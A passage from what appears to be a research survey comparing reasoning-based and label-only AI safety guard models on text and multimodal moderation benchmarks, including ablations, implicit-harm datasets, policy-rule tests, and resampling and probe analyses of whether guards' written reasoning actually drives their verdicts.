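Liu and colleagues also list text-only guards, scoring them zero on every test that includes images. On the text tests, where the comparison is fairer, the large margin disappears. WildGuard, a label-only guard whose training data is also in Liu and colleagues' corpus, scores 78.0 on both requests and responses. GuardReasoner-VL-7B scores 79.9 and 79.4. Its text-only predecessor, GuardReasoner-8B, scores higher than both, at 81.1 and 81.2.

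Liu and colleagues ran a more informative experiment on reasoning, in which they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on the same samples with and without the reasoning. The version with reasoning did better on both requests and responses. This comparison includes images and is evidence that reasoning helps, but it covers only the SFT stage. Without a label-only model that also went through reinforcement learning, it's unclear how much of the finished guard's accuracy depends on reasoning.

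### Two later reasoning guards

*GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to video and audio with 181,000 training samples. Its reinforcement learning differs from GuardReasoner-VL's in two ways. First, it uses only samples that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, so that GRPO has good and bad answers to compare. Second, the reward penalises length beyond a target only when both labels are right, so the model can still reason at length on difficult samples. With this penalty, the 7B model's average output fell from 280 tokens to 177. F1 was 86.4 on requests and 72.9 on responses, slightly higher than after SFT alone.

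On requests with images, GuardReasoner-Omni-7B scores 92.4 and GuardReasoner-VL-7B scores 76.1. The newer model's corpus includes training data from four of the five collections in that test, while the older model's corpus draws directly on only two, so the difference in data could explain much of the gap. On text requests, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, a label-only guard from Alibaba, scores 84.3 on its looser setting, compared with 83.8 for the better of the two GuardReasoner-Omni models. The ablation in *GuardReasoner-Omni* compares training stages and rewards, but every version it tests uses reasoning, so it doesn't show what reasoning contributes.

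*From Sparse Decisions to Dense Reasoning* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents UniMod, which replaces free-form reasoning with fixed steps. The model describes the evidence, assesses the text and the image, names the type of risk, decides whether to allow the request and writes a reply. Training can reward each step separately, so the model can still be rewarded for describing the image correctly when its verdict is wrong.

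UniMod needs much less data than GuardReasoner-VL. UniMod-3B used about 18,000 samples and averages 91.3 F1 on two image benchmarks, compared with 83.8 for GuardReasoner-VL-7B. On five text benchmarks, GuardReasoner-VL-7B leads by 86.4 to 80.1. The larger UniMod model scores 4.3 points lower on images than the 3B version. ProGuard, another reasoning guard in the same comparison, drops 12 points on images between its 3B and 7B versions. If results vary this much between two sizes of one system, a lead of a few points over an unrelated system is poor evidence for or against reasoning.

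Gu and colleagues also trained versions that were rewarded only for the decision to allow or refuse, and these did worse. This result supports checking the intermediate steps during training. But both kinds of model write those steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model without them would do as well.

### ResponseGuard, a guard that writes nothing

Dongbin Na's *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, published in July 2026, introduced ResponseGuard, a label-only guard with 2 billion parameters. Na trained it on Liu and colleagues' corpus with the reasoning removed. The guard starts from an embedding model, which turns input into a vector (a list of numbers) instead of generating text.

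The request, the response and any image pass through the model once. ResponseGuard then takes the model's internal representation at the last token, which can draw on everything before it, as a summary of the whole input. This is the pooled representation, $h$. A small scoring head compares $h$ with six reference vectors learned during training, two for safe content and four for harmful content. For a group $c$ with $K_c$ reference vectors $r_k$, the score is

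$$z_c = \log\left(\frac{1}{K_c}\sum_{k=1}^{K_c} e^{\cos(h,\,r_k)/0.2}\right),$$

where cos is cosine similarity. The probability of harm is $\sigma(z_{\text{harm}} - z_{\text{safe}})$, with the same $\sigma$ as in the DPO loss.

Suppose the similarities are 0.6, 0.1, 0 and 0 for the harmful vectors, and 0.2 and 0.1 for the safe ones. The two averages are close, at 0.175 and 0.15. But the exponential gives the best match far more weight, so $z_{\text{harm}}$ is 1.78, $z_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.78 and the probability of harm is 73%. An input needs to resemble only one harmful vector to get a high score. The four vectors can therefore represent different kinds of harm, even though the training labels don't distinguish those kinds.

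The table gives F1 for ResponseGuard, for two similar guards that Na built on other models, and for the reasoning guards. The averages give larger test sets more weight.

| Guard | Reasons | Requests, text | Requests, all | Responses, text | Responses, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | Yes | 79.88 | 79.07 | 79.42 | 77.58 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | Yes | 78.74 | 78.71 | 78.83 | 76.56 |
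| GuardReasoner-VL-3B Eco | Yes | 78.43 | 77.39 | 79.31 | 77.14 |
| ResponseGuard-2B | No | 77.76 | 75.91 | 79.71 | 77.31 |
| SmolGuard-2B | No | 78.04 | 75.25 | 78.59 | 76.69 |
| SmolGuard-500M | No | 74.33 | 72.29 | 77.67 | 74.75 |

On responses, ResponseGuard leads the 3B reasoning guard by 0.75 points. That lead is too small to show that it is better, since the standard and Eco versions of the reasoning guard differ by nearly as much. The 7B reasoning guard, which Na's comparison leaves out, scores slightly higher than ResponseGuard. The lead over the 3B guard also depends on how the six test sets are weighted, because ResponseGuard does better on the three largest and worse on the three smallest. If all six counted equally, ResponseGuard would average 79.7 and the 3B reasoning guard 79.6. Even a tie is a good result for a smaller model that generates no text and, as Na emphasises, is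 fast enough to check a response while the assistant is still writing it.

On requests, the 3B reasoning guard leads by 2.8 points. About 2.3 of those points come from the two test sets with images and 0.5 from the six text sets. The image sets contain nearly half of the items, so they would account for about half of the gap even if reasoning helped equally on every set.

Na suggests that the image gap comes from perception, because both guards use frozen image encoders, the parts that turn a picture into numbers, and reasoning cannot recover a detail that the encoder missed. ResponseGuard's mistakes are consistent with this explanation. Its precision falls from 81.7% on text to 67.7% on images, while its recall falls only from 87.1% to 81.9%, so its main problem on images is flagging too many harmless ones.

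But a weakness that both guards share can't explain why one does better. Liu and colleagues describe their fine-tuning as full-parameter, so they may have trained their image encoder, whereas Na kept ResponseGuard's frozen. Reasoning may also have helped, especially on SPA-VL. Na treats this set as image-only, but it pairs each image with a question, and the guard may have to combine the two. Na measured how much attention the reasoning guard pays to images. Training ResponseGuard with an unfrozen encoder would test the explanation more directly, but Na did not do this.

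### Removing only the reasoning

ResponseGuard and GuardReasoner-VL share a corpus but differ in starting model, training objective and number of parameters trained, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) had already reported a cleaner comparison, though only on text.

Na used the 127,465 training examples from the text-only GuardReasoner. Each has written reasoning and labels for whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the assistant complied. Na trained two copies of the same model, one to write the reasoning and then the labels, and the other to write only the labels. Both used the same data, optimiser and schedule, and Na trained each version three times. With Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. With T5-base, an older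 and smaller model, it was 72.97 with reasoning and 80.02 without.

Na treats the large T5 gap as supporting evidence only and attributes it to exposure bias. During training, the model predicts each word of the reasoning from correct preceding text. At test time, it has to continue from its own text, so an early mistake can lead to others. With only 220 million parameters, T5-base may also be too small to write usable reasoning.

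The Llama result is better evidence, but it isn't precise enough to rule out a small effect. Each version was run three times, with a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points between runs. At that maximum, the data would be compatible with a true gain or loss of nearly one point. Each version was also trained on the data only once, without reinforcement learning. The released GuardReasoner-1B, which starts from the same Llama model and had fuller training with reasoning, scores 82.05, which is 0.63 points higher than Na's label-only version. Longer training on labels might close some of that gap.

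Na concludes that reasoning brings no measurable gain at 3 billion parameters either. The evidence is weaker here, because Na compares the released GuardReasoner-3B with LeanGuard, a different kind of model, instead of with a label-only copy of GuardReasoner-3B. LeanGuard is a 395-million-parameter encoder that processes the whole text at once and has a small output layer for each label. It averages 82.90, compared with 82.50 for GuardReasoner-3B.

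Na is the sole author of both sceptical papers. As of early December 2026, no independent team appears to have replicated either result or published a reply, although Na has released the code and models. Na describes same-base comparisons as missing from the literature on reasoning guards, but other researchers had already made them, including Liu and colleagues in their ablation.

In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) of NVIDIA trained Llama-3.1-8B on a text-only safety dataset, once with labels alone and once with reasoning written by the large model DeepSeek-R1. They also trained a version with two modes, including reasoning in only half of the examples. A marker in the prompt set the mode, so they could test the same weights with reasoning on and off.

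Zhu, Wen and colleagues made a similar comparison for OmniGuard, which handles text, images, video and audio. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on labels alone and another on labels, harm categories and explanations from larger models. OmniGuard's output lists the verdict first and the explanation last. The paper describes the explanation as an intermediate part of the decision, but if the model writes its output in that order, the explanation comes too late to affect the verdict.

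The table shows F1 in percent. The studies use different benchmarks, so only scores within a row are comparable.

| Model and test | Labels only | Trained with reasoning | Reasoning comes before the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base, text | 80.0 | 73.0 | Yes |
| Llama-3.2-1B, text | 81.4 | 81.4 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B, text | 83.2 | 84.1 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B in two modes, text | 83.2 | 84.6 | Yes |
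| Llama-3.1-8B in two modes, text | 83.2 | 84.7 | No |
| OmniGuard-7B, text | 75.7 | 77.2 | No |
| OmniGuard-7B, images | 74.0 | 75.2 | No |
| OmniGuard-7B, video | 79.8 | 81.4 | No |
| OmniGuard-7B, audio | 63.7 | 65.8 | No |

The NVIDIA team's gain of 0.9 points is within Na's margin of error, so it doesn't contradict Na's result. Model size could also matter. The gains come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while Na's have 1.24 billion or fewer, and a small model is more likely to write poor reasoning.

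The two-mode model scores 1.5 points more than the label-only model when it answers immediately, and turning on its reasoning does not raise the score further. OmniGuard also improves without reasoning before its verdict. Both results match what Xu and colleagues found for hateful memes with ProKDA, which learns from explanations but answers in one word. Training on reasoning seems to help more than generating it before answering, at least on standard benchmarks.

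The gains are small, though, and reasoning may not account for all of them. OmniGuard's label-only version may have lacked the harm categories as well as the explanations, and richer labels alone can help. Sreedhar and colleagues averaged four answers per test item, which reduces sampling noise but doesn't show how much the result would change if they retrained the model.

OmniGuard also reports that training on labels alone lowered accuracy on two tests that combine text with video or audio, while training with explanations raised it. It reports only accuracy for these tests, as it does for test sets that contain only unsafe items. If these two tests also contain only unsafe items, a guard could improve its score just by flagging more.

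Sreedhar and colleagues report that reasoning may also reduce the amount of training data needed. Their model scored 84.2 after training on 5,000 examples with reasoning, matching its score with the full dataset, and 82.8 with only 500. They mainly compare these results with a label-only model that was trained on the full dataset and scored 83.2. To show that reasoning caused the efficiency, they would need label-only models trained on the same small samples. LeanGuard also did well with less data, scoring 81.4 after training on a quarter of its corpus, but that was still about 32,000 examples.

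In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (October 2026) tried to keep the reasoning without generating it as text. Their teacher model writes out the most plausible harmless interpretation of a request, then the most plausible harmful one, and then compares them. Their text-only guard, LR-Guard, replaces this written reasoning with 32 special tokens, which it processes in one pass. Training pushes its internal representations at those tokens towards the teacher's representations of the written reasoning.

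The team trained LR-Guard on three datasets in turn and tested each version on all three. It beat its teacher in six of the nine combinations, and the two never differed by more than 1.5 points. LR-Guard may have overtaken its teacher because it also learned directly from the correct labels, and its training ignored the teacher's verdict when that verdict was wrong. The result is further evidence that a guard can answer accurately without writing its reasoning first. It doesn't show that labels alone would have been enough, because written reasoning still shaped LR-Guard's training.

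### Easy benchmarks or unnecessary reasoning

Na offers two readings of the LeanGuard result. Current benchmarks may be too easy to show a benefit from reasoning, or researchers may never have established that guards need it. Both can be true. If the benchmarks are too easy, a platform that drops reasoning could lose accuracy on difficult cases that the benchmarks don't contain. If moderation doesn't need reasoning, the platform would lose only the explanations.

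Some of Na's results suggest that simple cues are enough for most test items. LeanGuard matches GuardReasoner-1B even when its input is limited to 512 tokens of each conversation. It still scores 80.6 with 30% of its training labels deliberately corrupted. The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because random errors partly cancel out over 127,000 examples, even when the task is hard.

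Na also points out that a single linear measurement of LeanGuard's internal representation separates harmful from harmless items well, with an AUROC of 0.926. Na takes this to mean that the decision has no chain of steps for reasoning to work through. However, LeanGuard's output layers can only draw linear boundaries, so training pushes the rest of the model to represent harmful and harmless items in a way that such boundaries can separate. A difficult task could produce the same pattern if the earlier layers had learned to do the difficult part.

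The benchmarks also remain difficult for guards. On SafeRLHF, a set of 2,000 responses, GuardReasoner-VL-3B scores 66.4 and ResponseGuard 69.6. The highest score among the 25 models in Liu and colleagues' comparison is 72.1, from BeaverDam, an older guard that writes no reasoning. A benchmark can be hard without rewarding reasoning, probably because many of the remaining errors concern where the annotators drew the line between harmful and harmless. A guard can't work that out by reasoning if nobody has written the rule down.

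Na expects reasoning to help when a policy has several steps, when rules interact, or when the guard must look something up, and names multimodal moderation as the next area to test. ResponseGuard did not provide that test because it changed the starting model as well as the reasoning. The two multimodal comparisons that used the same base model, by Liu and colleagues and by OmniGuard's developers, both favour training on reasoning. Neither shows whether a guard trained on reasoning also needs to write out its reasoning when a request includes an image. Training one vision-language guard to work both with and without written reasoning, as Sreedhar and colleagues did for text, would answer that question directly.

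## Implicit harm and written policies

Written reasoning might help only on difficult cases, such as a meme whose harm the viewer has to infer or a post that falls under an exception to a rule. If so, benchmarks with few such cases would understate its benefit. Several teams have built datasets of these cases. Reasoning often helps on image-text pairs with implicit harm, but the gains depend on the model, the prompt and the source of the data. When models apply written policies, telling them to reason has made little difference so far.

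### Pairs that are harmless apart

In *ShieldVLM*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 2,100 pairs whose image and text are harmful only in combination, in seven categories from discrimination to misinformation. About 30% came from existing benchmarks. For the rest, GPT-4o listed harmful scenarios and split each one into a harmless text and a harmless image description, from which an image generator made the image. GPT-4o and then human reviewers checked that the text and image were each harmless alone and that the pair still conveyed the harm.

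The team then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 4,238 examples, half of them safe. Given the correct label, GPT-4o wrote the reasoning for each example, which covers the text and image separately, then what they imply together, then the risk. The resulting guard, ShieldVLM, writes reasoning in the same form before its verdict.

The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three kinds of input: statements, prompts to an AI assistant, and dialogues. Cui and colleagues trained a separate version of ShieldVLM for each column. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they changed only the instructions.

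| Model and test | Verdict only | Verdict, then reasoning | Reasoning, then verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, implicit harm | 70.2 | 70.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4o, explicit harm | 85.6 | 85.5 | 86.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, implicit harm | 73.9 | 75.2 | 77.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, explicit harm | 84.2 | 86.3 | 86.5 |
| ShieldVLM, implicit harm | 84.2 | 84.4 | 85.0 |
| ShieldVLM, explicit harm | 83.7 | 81.9 | 89.2 |

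All three models were most accurate when they reasoned first. GPT-4o and Claude gained about three points on implicit harm and less on explicit harm, which fits the idea that reasoning helps most with implicit harm. ShieldVLM instead gained more on explicit harm, where accuracy rose 5.5 points, than on implicit harm, where the 0.8-point gain could easily be chance.

Cui and colleagues suspect that the version trained on labels alone learned superficial patterns in the implicit data. This is likely, because the safe statements in the training set came from a collection of ordinary captioned photos, while most of the harmful ones had generated images. A model could score well by telling the two kinds of picture apart, if the safe test items came from similar sources. This would fail on the explicit test, which draws on other datasets. If so, ShieldVLM's reasoning helped with unfamiliar data,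 and it may have mattered little that the harm was explicit.

ShieldVLM also provides some of the missing evidence on whether a multimodal guard needs to write its reasoning before its verdict. On the unfamiliar data, the version that reasoned first scored 7.3 points higher than the version that gave the same kind of reasoning afterwards. This conflicts with the results from ProKDA and the text-only guards, where explanations helped mainly as training material. However, the paper gives only one result for each version, so another training run might show a smaller difference.

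### A controlled test of implicit harm

*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* uses a stricter design. Its dataset, MuPHI, has 1,630 image-text pairs, 659 of them harmful. To make a harmless counterpart, the researchers kept the image and replaced the caption. For example, a picture of someone eating with chopsticks is harmful with the caption "strange food tastes", which disparages East Asian food, but harmless with "lunch break". The pairs are meant to require no pop culture knowledge, so that a mistake reflects a failure to combine the image with the text.

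The researchers tested seven models with three prompts. The plainest prompt asks for a verdict and an explanation, so it still allows some reasoning. The table gives the average macro-F1 across the seven models, calculated from their individual scores.

| Prompt | MuPHI | Hateful Memes |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict with an explanation | 57.3 | 57.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, then verdict | 58.6 | 48.5 |
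| Image and text described separately, then verdict | 71.8 | 58.4 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped slightly on MuPHI and lowered the scores of six of the seven models on Hateful Memes. These results are only weak evidence that reasoning suits implicit harm, because the average gain on MuPHI is small and the test set has only 96 pairs, which puts the standard error of a single model's accuracy at around five points.

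Describing the image and text separately raised the six open models' scores by an average of 17.5 points, which is too large a gain to be chance. With the plain prompt, these models had caught at least 87.5% of the harmful pairs but passed fewer than half of the harmless ones, so they flagged too much. The researchers attribute the gain to a correction of this bias. Reasoning also often reduced such biases in the zero-shot comparisons on Hateful Memes. GPT-5.5, which didn't flag too much with the plain prompt, scored 3.4 points lower with the separate descriptions. The descriptions corrected two of its verdicts and spoiled five, all on harmful pairs.

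The models' explanations suggest that their reasoning tends to fail when they have to combine the image with the text. GPT-5.4-mini compared the open models' explanations with ones that people had corrected. At least 87.5% of the explanations described the image adequately, and at least 87.5% described the text adequately, but only 52% to 76%, depending on the model and prompt, identified why the combination was harmful. In one case, a model correctly described a machine with $100 bills coming out of it and the caption "look like a million bucks", but treated the caption as a harmless idiom and missed the hint of counterfeiting.

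### Rewarding the connection between image and text

To train that missing step, the researchers developed a method called CHIL. The model first learns to output labels, then goes through GRPO with a reward for its reasoning as well as its verdict. For an answer in the right format, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.4\,s & \text{if the verdict is right,}\\ -1 + 0.1\,s & \text{if it is wrong,}\end{cases}$$

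where $s$ is a score from 0 to 1 for the reasoning. A right verdict therefore earns between 1 and 1.4, and a wrong one between −1 and −0.9. As with ExPO-HM's entropy reward, the model can still learn from a meme when all its verdicts are right, because some answers have better reasoning than others.

A small text-only model, the verifier, sets $s$. It checks whether the reasoning connects something in the image with something in the text, whether each step is based on stated evidence, and whether the verdict follows. Because the verifier does not receive the image, reasoning that relies on an invented visual detail can still receive the maximum score if it is consistent.

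The researchers trained three models on each of four collections and tested them on the other three. When the training data came from MuPHI, Harm-C or Harm-P, CHIL beat the label-trained starting model in all 27 comparisons, by an average of 2.5 points of macro-F1. Training on Hateful Memes raised scores on that collection by 8.9 points on average, but lowered scores on the other collections in seven of nine comparisons. The researchers suggest that inconsistent labels in Hateful Memes may explain this, since training a model to reason towards a questionable label could make it rely more on whatever produced that label.

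The starting models in these comparisons seem to have reasoned at test time, although they had been trained only to output a label, which probably put them at a disadvantage. The paper also reports a fairer comparison, with a label-trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B that answers with a single token. After training on MuPHI, this model averages 59.6 on the other three collections and CHIL averages 62.7. After training on Hateful Memes, the single-token model averages 64.2 and CHIL averages 45.4. Whether reasoning carries over to new data evidently depends on the training data.

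The verifier doesn't seem to be responsible for the gains on new data. The researchers trained versions on MuPHI with a reward for the verdict alone, and these did about as well on the other collections; adding the verifier changed their average by −1.5 to +0.1 points. In this experiment, InternVL3-8B did worse on new data after reinforcement learning with the verifier (53.9) than before it (57.7), which is hard to reconcile with the 27 wins.

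The verifier slightly improved the explanations, according to a judge not used in training. It also raised scores on some of the training datasets. On Harm-C, for example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 77.0 with the verifier, 55.0 with a reward for the verdict alone, and 74.2 after ordinary label training. So the verifier may sometimes keep reinforcement learning from going wrong, even if it doesn't help the model generalise.

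### Overt and covert jokes

Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues (2026), in *Harm or Humor*, collected 3,000 written jokes, 6,005 memes and 1,202 short videos, mostly in English and Arabic. Seven annotators labelled each item as safe or harmful, and the harmful ones as explicit or implicit. One implicitly harmful joke compares a wife to treasure because finding her takes a map and a shovel. The wording is inoffensive, and readers see the harm only if they infer that she is buried.

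All the models caught far more explicit harm than implicit harm in English memes, except for a few open models that caught almost nothing. The table shows the share of harmful English memes that the commercial models caught.

| Model | Implicit harm (%) | Explicit harm (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 49.7 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.1 | 80.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.7 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.5 | 61.3 |

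GPT-5.2 ran with high reasoning effort, and the two Gemini models think by default. Sharshar and colleagues included GPT-4o, which has no reasoning setting, for comparison. But GPT-4o is older and was trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The results were also mixed. Both Gemini models caught less implicit harm than GPT-4o, while GPT-5.2 caught more, though on Arabic memes GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o each caught 42.0%.

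GPT-5.2 may also have had a lower threshold for calling a meme harmful. The published scores imply that it flagged about 14% of the safe English memes, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. GPT-5.2 had a larger lead on written English jokes, where it caught 87.9% of the implicit harm and GPT-4o caught 78.7%, but that comparison has the same flaw. Running GPT-5.2 at low and high reasoning effort would have been a much better test.

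Some harm was also missed because the annotators and the models applied different standards. The annotators counted a joke as harmful if it had a sexual, violent or racial theme that could cause discomfort. The prompts for the models were vaguer or stressed other things, such as an intent to demean. For example, GPT-5.2 recognised the innuendo in a pun about genitals but labelled it harmless because it targeted nobody. More reasoning can't fix this mismatch unless the prompt states the annotators' rule.

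### Rules that change with the setting

*GMP* does state the rules, though only for text in English. Its two tasks gave different results in a test of thinking mode. In the tagging task, a model must list every violation in a post, choosing from 12 types such as insults and drug abuse. In the rules task, it must decide whether a post breaks the rules of a particular setting. For instance, an esports chat allows general insults but forbids gender-based ones, while a shopping site's reviews section forbids all insults.

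The researchers ran DeepSeek-v3.1 and GLM-4.5, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, with thinking off and then on.

| Measure | DeepSeek-v3.1 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging: macro-F1 | 0.57 → 0.47 | 0.58 → 0.52 |
| Tagging: average share of a post's violations found | 0.86 → 0.63 | 0.85 → 0.79 |
| Tagging: share of safe posts passed | 0.97 → 0.94 | 0.96 → 0.92 |
| Rules: average F1 | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.57 → 0.55 |

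The fall from 0.57 to 0.47 is therefore in tagging. Thinking improved DeepSeek's score on applying changing rules but slightly lowered GLM-4.5's, so the evidence from the two models is mixed.

The researchers nevertheless conclude that thinking can harm strict adherence to rules. They suggest that overthinking leads a model away from its literal instructions, but this is a hypothesis, because they measured only scores, response times and token counts. It also fits the scores poorly, since DeepSeek improved on the task that depends most on literal instructions. A simpler description of the tagging results is that both models listed fewer of the violations in each post, perhaps because they reasoned their way to the main problem and neglected the rest. Reading the models' reasoning would help distinguish these explanations.

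The labelling method may also exaggerate DeepSeek's loss. Three language models, including DeepSeek-v3.1, labelled the posts, and human experts decided when all three disagreed. If DeepSeek labelled the posts with thinking off, the labels would agree better with its answers in that mode. GLM-4.5 wasn't one of the three, and its macro-F1 still fell by 0.06, compared with 0.10 for DeepSeek, so the labels can't be the whole explanation.

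### Where models fail in applying a policy

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RuleSafe-VL*, test the use of policies on images and text together. They took public policies on nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic injuries from platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok, broke them down into 93 small rules, and recorded 92 relations between the rules. For example, a policy might prohibit depictions of sexual violence but allow those meant to condemn it, in which case the rule about purpose overrides the prohibition. In other relations, one rule is a condition for another, one changes how strictly another applies, or both apply together without affecting each other.

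The benchmark has 2,166 image-text cases. In 1,248 of them, the correct response is that the case can't be decided yet, because the outcome depends on an audience or purpose that the case doesn't reveal. Lu and colleagues test each step separately. A model has to identify the rules that apply, work out how they interact, recognise whether the evidence is sufficient, and decide the case once it learns the missing context. The table shows macro-F1 in percent for the first three steps. The last column shows the share of cases that a model decided correctly in every context it was given.

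| Model | Rules that apply | How rules interact | Whether evidence is sufficient | Right in every context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.3 | 63.4 | 58.6 | 34.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 68.8 | 64.8 | 38.6 | 28.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.8 | 55.5 | 51.7 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.0 | 37.1 | 59.2 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 43.6 | 19.8 | 47.0 | 2.1 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | – | 6.6 | 45.6 | – |
| Human experts | 91.2 | 86.7 | 88.9 | 84.2 |

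Lu and colleagues call the interaction of rules the main bottleneck. That is true of the open models, but the three commercial models did worse at recognising missing evidence than at identifying how rules interact. Their low scores are more striking because the question about missing evidence has only two possible answers, while rules can relate in four ways. Gemini's 38.6 is close to the 36.6 that a model would get by calling every case undecidable. For a platform, this weakness may matter more than the others, since a model that can't recognise missing evidence can't identify which cases to pass to a person.

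The reasoning guard GuardReasoner-VL-3B scored 6.6 on how rules interact, while its starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, scored 19.8. The guard was also no better than that model at recognising missing evidence. Its training taught it to reason towards "harmful" or "unharmful", and that skill evidently didn't extend to interpreting a policy.

Lu and colleagues directly tested how reasoning affects one step, judging whether the evidence is sufficient. They gave nine models a prompt that guided them through the case before they answered. Five models improved, three got worse and one didn't change. Changes ranged from −4.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to +2.2 for Gemini 3.1, and averaged zero. Giving the models the list of rules and relations instead helped eight of the nine, with an average gain of two points across all nine. Any model that thinks by default may have reasoned under every prompt, so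 these results concern reasoning instructions, and thinking mode could have a different effect. The team also didn't test the reasoning prompt on the interaction of rules, where it might have helped more.

### Judging adverts by a platform's rules

Reasoning could help with moderating adverts, because a violation often lies in a mismatch, such as accurate pictures with a misleading voice-over. In *BLM-Guard*, presented at the AI conference AAAI, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built for short video adverts at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. A larger model wrote training examples with four steps: describing the pictures and speech, checking whether the two agree, looking for violations and reaching a verdict. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the system for naming the right violation, for following the format, and for reasoning that another model rated highly.

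BLM-Guard, which starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, outperformed every model that Yang and colleagues compared it with. But it had been trained on labelled adverts from the platform and the general-purpose models had not, so its lead doesn't show how much the reasoning helped.

A general-purpose model can write better-rated reasoning than another and still be worse at finding the right rule. GPT-4o rated how consistent each model's reasoning was with moderation principles, on a scale from 0 to 1. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking scored 0.70 and the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.64. Yet Kimi identified both the general kind of risk and the specific violation in only 51% of adverts, compared with 70% for Qwen. Kimi caught more of the risky adverts (90% vs. 58%) but had lower precision (59% vs. 83%). The two models differ in too many ways to attribute any of these results to thinking.

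### Difficulty is a poor guide

These results don't support a simple rule that reasoning helps more on harder tasks. RuleSafe-VL is difficult for every model, but the reasoning prompt brought no average gain. Reasoning brought large gains on ArMeme, which is also difficult, but mostly for models that had scored below random guessing.

The kind of mistake a model makes may be a better guide to when reasoning helps. Reasoning seems most useful when the image, text and prompt contain everything needed for the verdict, but the model's first answer is wrong. The open models that flagged nearly every MuPHI pair are the clearest example. Reasoning helps less when the annotators followed a standard that the prompt doesn't state, as in *Harm or Humor*, or when the model can't carry out one of the steps. Training can supply the missing standard or skill, as ExPO-HM's warm-up on a policy manual did.

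This account is a guess, because it comes from comparing studies with different models, prompts and data. To test it directly, researchers could sort cases in advance by what they require, such as an inference from the image, outside knowledge or an exception to a stated rule. They could then run one vision-language model on all the cases with thinking on and off.

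## What the written reasoning contributes to the verdict

When a guard model writes several steps of reasoning before answering "harmful", it may have needed those steps to reach the verdict, or it may have been going to give that verdict anyway and written steps to fit. In the second case, an operator could drop the reasoning without losing accuracy, and a moderator reading it would not learn the real grounds for the decision. Accuracy scores can't be used to distinguish the two cases, because a guard can score the same with and without reasoning while giving different verdicts on many inputs.

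### Drawing several chains for one input

In a resampling test, researchers give a model the same input several times, let it write a new chain of thought each time and count how often the verdict changes. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na ran this test on GuardReasoner-VL-3B with five chains per input. If $\hat{y}(c)$ is the verdict that follows chain $c$, the flip rate is

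$$\phi = \Pr[\hat{y}(c) \neq \hat{y}(c')],$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are two chains drawn independently for the same input. If four of the five chains end in "harmful" and one in "harmless", four of the ten possible pairs disagree, so that input has a flip rate of 0.4.

The average was 2.5% on text and 7.8% on images. The text figure would result if about 6% of inputs split four to one and the rest never changed. For images, about 20% would have to split that way. Na concludes that the reasoning may be largely post-hoc, justifying a verdict the guard would have given anyway. The guard's training makes this plausible, since GPT-4o had the correct labels when it wrote the example chains, and Liu and colleagues' reward never depended on the content of the reasoning.

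Na reads the higher rate on images as a sign that reasoning contributes slightly more to the verdict where perception is harder. It could also mean that the guard is closer to undecided on images, so random variation would change more verdicts.

The correlation between the length of the reasoning and the correctness of the verdict was close to zero (−0.03). Na takes this to suggest that removing the reasoning would change little. But the correlation compares different inputs. If the guard writes more about difficult inputs and the extra reasoning helps, the two effects could cancel out. This is a real possibility because Liu and colleagues' reward encouraged longer reasoning on inputs that the guard got wrong. The correlation also covers only the lengths that the guard writes, around 238 tokens, and having no reasoning at all is far outside that range.

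Stable verdicts are also weak evidence that the guard decided before reasoning. The flip rate would be near zero if the reasoning had no effect, but also if it reliably led to the same conclusion. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 on paper five times will probably get 408 every time, even though the working produces the answer. Consistent verdicts can also be consistently wrong, since the guard may misread a picture in all five chains. The test does show that a majority vote over several chains would change few verdicts.

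### Reading the verdict from hidden states

In the earlier text-only study that introduced LeanGuard, Na sampled several reasoning chains from a guard and found that a majority vote over them changed the verdict on 5.08% of inputs. Na also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise harmful inputs from the guard's hidden state at the verdict. The hidden state is the list of numbers the model computes at each token. Na then applied the probe to an early and a middle token of the reasoning. The probe's confidence in "harmful" was about 0.67 at both the early token and the verdict.

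Na concludes that the guard fixes its verdict before it writes its reasoning. However, all three readings were taken after the guard had started writing. A reading at the end of the input, before the first word of reasoning, would have tested the claim more directly. If 0.67 is an average over many inputs, it could also have stayed flat while the readings for individual inputs rose and fell.

The probe may also be detecting the topic instead of the verdict. A question about how to recognise a scam and a request to write one have much in common, and a guard could represent "this is about fraud" from the first token before it has distinguished between the two. Testing inputs on which resampled chains reach different verdicts would help to settle this. If the early reading predicted each chain's verdict, the guard would already have been favouring that verdict at that point.

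### No new information, but possibly an easier decision

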